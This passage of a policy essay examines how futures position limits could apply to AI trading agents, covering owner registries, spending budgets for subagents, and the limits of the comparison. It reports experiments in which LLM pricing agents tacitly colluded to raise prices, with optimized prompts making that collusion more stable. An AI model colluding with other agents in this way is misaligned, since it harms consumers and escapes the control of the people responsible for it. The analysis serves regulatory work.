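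An influential version by Sara Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in such a market for 300 rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that the agents had a memory of recent rounds and were instructed to maximize long-run profit. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the experiment tested whether agents would behave collusively when nobody had told or intended them to.

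*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used much the same prompts with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Tacit collusion emerged even though the agents started out believing that prices should be near the competitive level. Larger versions behaved similarly. If anything, random noise in the market made collusion worse rather than disrupting it.

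The number of sellers strongly affects how much AI agents raise prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), also based on DeepSeek-R1, found that two patient agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive benchmark, while four raised them 11 percent and five only 3 percent. Three took longer to coordinate than two but could reach even higher prices. Two agents that cared only about the current round did not collude. When two patient agents had different data, the increase fell from 22 to 7 percent.

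These results suggest that copies are most likely to coordinate when a few patient agents with the same information dominate a market. Two large holders near expiry could nearly meet these conditions, but a million small customers would not, which is another reason to count the customers' positions separately.

The evidence gives less support to a rule based on which model an agent runs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that coordination broke down when a language model faced a Q-learner, a simpler program that learns by trial and error. But two different language models may be similar enough to coordinate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had AI buyers and sellers post offers to each other, using GPT-4.1 in most tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison. Sellers running different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers all running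 the same one. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, same-model pairs also seem to have colluded no more strongly than mixed pairs.

A rule that combined only copies of one model could therefore miss coordination between different models and restrict copies that don't coordinate. Regulators may do better to examine the agents' instructions and the channels between agents. In the double auctions, sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages in ordinary language. A regulator with access to such messages could apply the agreement test directly.

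*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that instructions can make collusion between pricing agents more stable. An automated process revised the agents' prompts over several rounds. With the original prompts, prices were unstable and collusion appeared only in the averages. Agents given the revised prompts priced more steadily, and their collusion carried over to markets they hadn't seen before. The revised prompts included strategies such as keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoiding ties. A company that tuned one prompt for profit and gave it to all its customers could therefore spread a coordinated strategy without meaning to.

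None of these experiments let agents build up a large stock of a scarce good and refuse to sell it. The auction agents could trade only one lot per round, and the pricing agents had no stock to withhold. The pricing agents also met hundreds of times, so each could punish the other for undercutting it, while a trader who sells before the others in a squeeze can take the profit and leave. The results are good evidence that separate instances can coordinate without messages, but weak evidence that they would corner a market. A more relevant experiment would give several copies long positions in one expiring contract and measure how often they jointly refused to sell.

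### Linking instances to a responsible person

To combine holdings under common control, a regulator must be able to trace each instance to the person or company responsible for it. Identifying the model isn't enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model hash, a code calculated from the model itself, can group agents that run the same release but can't tell them apart. Grouping by hash would put the two strangers in one group with everyone else who uses that model.

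*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual instances, so that investigators can attribute each action to the copy that took it. These identifiers help enforce a position limit only if they are linked to the owner. Without that link, the nine instances in the example look like nine small traders, as Cutten's accounts did. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry in which every agent has a permanent identifier and a named human owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that the link need not be public. An authorized body could look up the owner when it needed to, much as the CFTC receives traders' names but publishes only group totals.

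*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this kind of identification "thin" and distinguishes it from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. In the paper's example, an agent starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The 18 instances could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18 agents, because each has its own tasks and memories.

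A position limit can mostly avoid that puzzle, because if one person owns everything the 18 instances hold, the total is the same however many agents they count as. Thick identity matters when no human really directs the trading, which Arbel and colleagues expect to become more common. They propose "A-corps", companies that humans own but AIs manage, with a digital certificate for every official act. They argue that an AI manager would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because otherwise it could lose the company's resources.

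A-corps would give a regulator a legal holder to count, but the regulator would still need aggregation rules. If one person owned ten A-corps that each held 100 units, an ownership test would have to combine them into a single position of 1,000. If the ten had different owners but their AI managers cooperated, the regulator would again have to look for an agreement.

Identifiers of this kind were new when a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) discussed them. The update said it was too early to tell whether they would be practical at scale, and listed cost and tampering among the obstacles. A registry would also depend on truthful entries, and Chinatex did not give the CFTC truthful information.

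### Spending limits and a register of holdings

A regulator also needs a record of what each instance holds. Developers of payment systems for AI agents have worked on the closely related problem of stopping an agent from passing on more spending power than it has.

*AIP* (2026) uses a simple spending ceiling. An agent can authorize another to spend up to 50 cents on a task, but the check at the time of use doesn't track cumulative spending. AIP leaves it to the software that runs the agents to keep the total within bounds. If an agent with a limit of 100 units gave eight subagents ceilings of 50 each, the ceilings alone would permit 400 units.

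In *Bounded Agents* (2026), ceilings can only shrink as work passes down a chain of agents. This doesn't by itself limit the total, because eight subagents can each have a lower ceiling than their parent and still exceed the parent's ceiling together. The design therefore also checks a record of earlier actions before each new one.

*AESP* (2026) subtracts each subagent's allowance from what its parent agent has left, and charges every purchase to the parent's budget too. With a limit of 100, an agent that had used 10 could give four subagents 20 each. It would then have 10 left, too little for a fifth. The group's total can never exceed 100. The human owner must also approve each new subagent, which helps establish who is responsible but would be slow for an agent that starts dozens.

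Such systems can fail in ordinary ways. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool that splits budgets between agents, accepted negative amounts until its developers fixed the error, so an agent could hand over an allowance of minus 20 and end up with 20 more than it started with. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, offers a budget that a program can't copy or spend twice. But any part of the program with permission to create budgets can still create a new one, much as a trader might open another account.

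A lost message can also make a group of agents buy more than it intended. If a subagent orders 20 units and the confirmation never arrives, the parent may assume the order failed and place it again, leaving the group with 40. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, argue that allocating budgets between parent and child doesn't prevent this. Their system reserves the maximum cost before an order goes out, and a gateway checks for a signed permit before accepting the order. Spending stayed within the budget in the crashes, repeated messages and late completions they evaluated.

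One advantage of a reservation system over the CFTC's position reports is that it can block a purchase before it happens. It could also ease the difficulty Judge Markey saw in the Hunt case, where relatives had to compare positions to stay within a joint limit. A budget server can approve or reject an order without revealing to any subagent what the others hold.

A position limit caps how much a trader holds, while a spending budget caps how much an agent buys. An agent that buys 20 units, sells them and buys 20 more has used 40 units of its budget but holds only 20. If the budget resets to 100 units each day, the agent could accumulate 500 in five days. To enforce a position limit, the system would have to deduct units when an agent buys and restore them when it sells. It would also have to cover all of a person's agents, since someone with accounts at two companies could start a separate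 group at each.

No rule yet settles how responsibility should pass upward in a group of AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how a subagent's violations should count toward a fleet-wide limit. The CFTC's rule for companies, under which the parent counts all the positions it controls, would be a workable default.

### Where the comparison fails

Futures limits rely on a common unit. Every corn contract is the same size, so a regulator can easily add up the positions in ten accounts. An AI system may hold money, computing capacity, online accounts and data, which have no common measure. A regulator would have to cap each one separately or convert them all to a single value that changes with prices.

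Computing capacity may soon have a standard unit that a cap could use, because a successful futures contract would have to define one. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC asked for comment in August 2026 on futures and other derivatives based on computing capacity. Selig has argued that businesses will need to hedge their computing costs, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC’s Selig Sees Role for Compute Futures, Rules for AI Trading Agents* (2026). *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) describes CME's complaint that its contract was under long review while the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. A limit on the futures alone would not restrict an AI company that owned data centers, just as limits on silver futures did not restrict the Hunts' bullion.

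Setting the size of the cap is harder. The CFTC can base its spot-month limits on deliverable supply because shorts must deliver by a known date. No one has a comparable obligation to deliver computing capacity to an AI agent, and most of what an agent might hold never expires. A regulator could still apply the method of counting holders to AI agents, but would need another reason to choose a cap of 100 units over 1,000.

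Exemptions would be difficult as well. A grain company can justify a large short position by showing the grain in its silos. An AI company that wants a million processors can point only to its plans, which are more like a merchant's forecast of future business than grain in storage. Accepting such plans might exempt all the largest holders, while rejecting them could mean that the cap stops useful work that has nothing to do with controlling a market.

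Subagents also last for less time than brokerage accounts. A subagent may exist for minutes, while an account usually lasts for months. In Arbel and colleagues' story, some of the agents that helped cause the trouble had shut down months before anyone investigated. A daily report like the CFTC's could miss a subagent that started and finished between two closes. Someone would still own its units, so the register would have to record the owner at the time of each purchase.

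Finally, an AI model can influence a market without holding any positions. Suppose a million people ask the same model which commodity to buy, receive the same answer and place the orders themselves. Applied literally, the CFTC's policy on managers who regularly follow someone else's trading suggestions could make the model's developer responsible for all their positions, even though the developer placed no orders and may not know that anyone traded.
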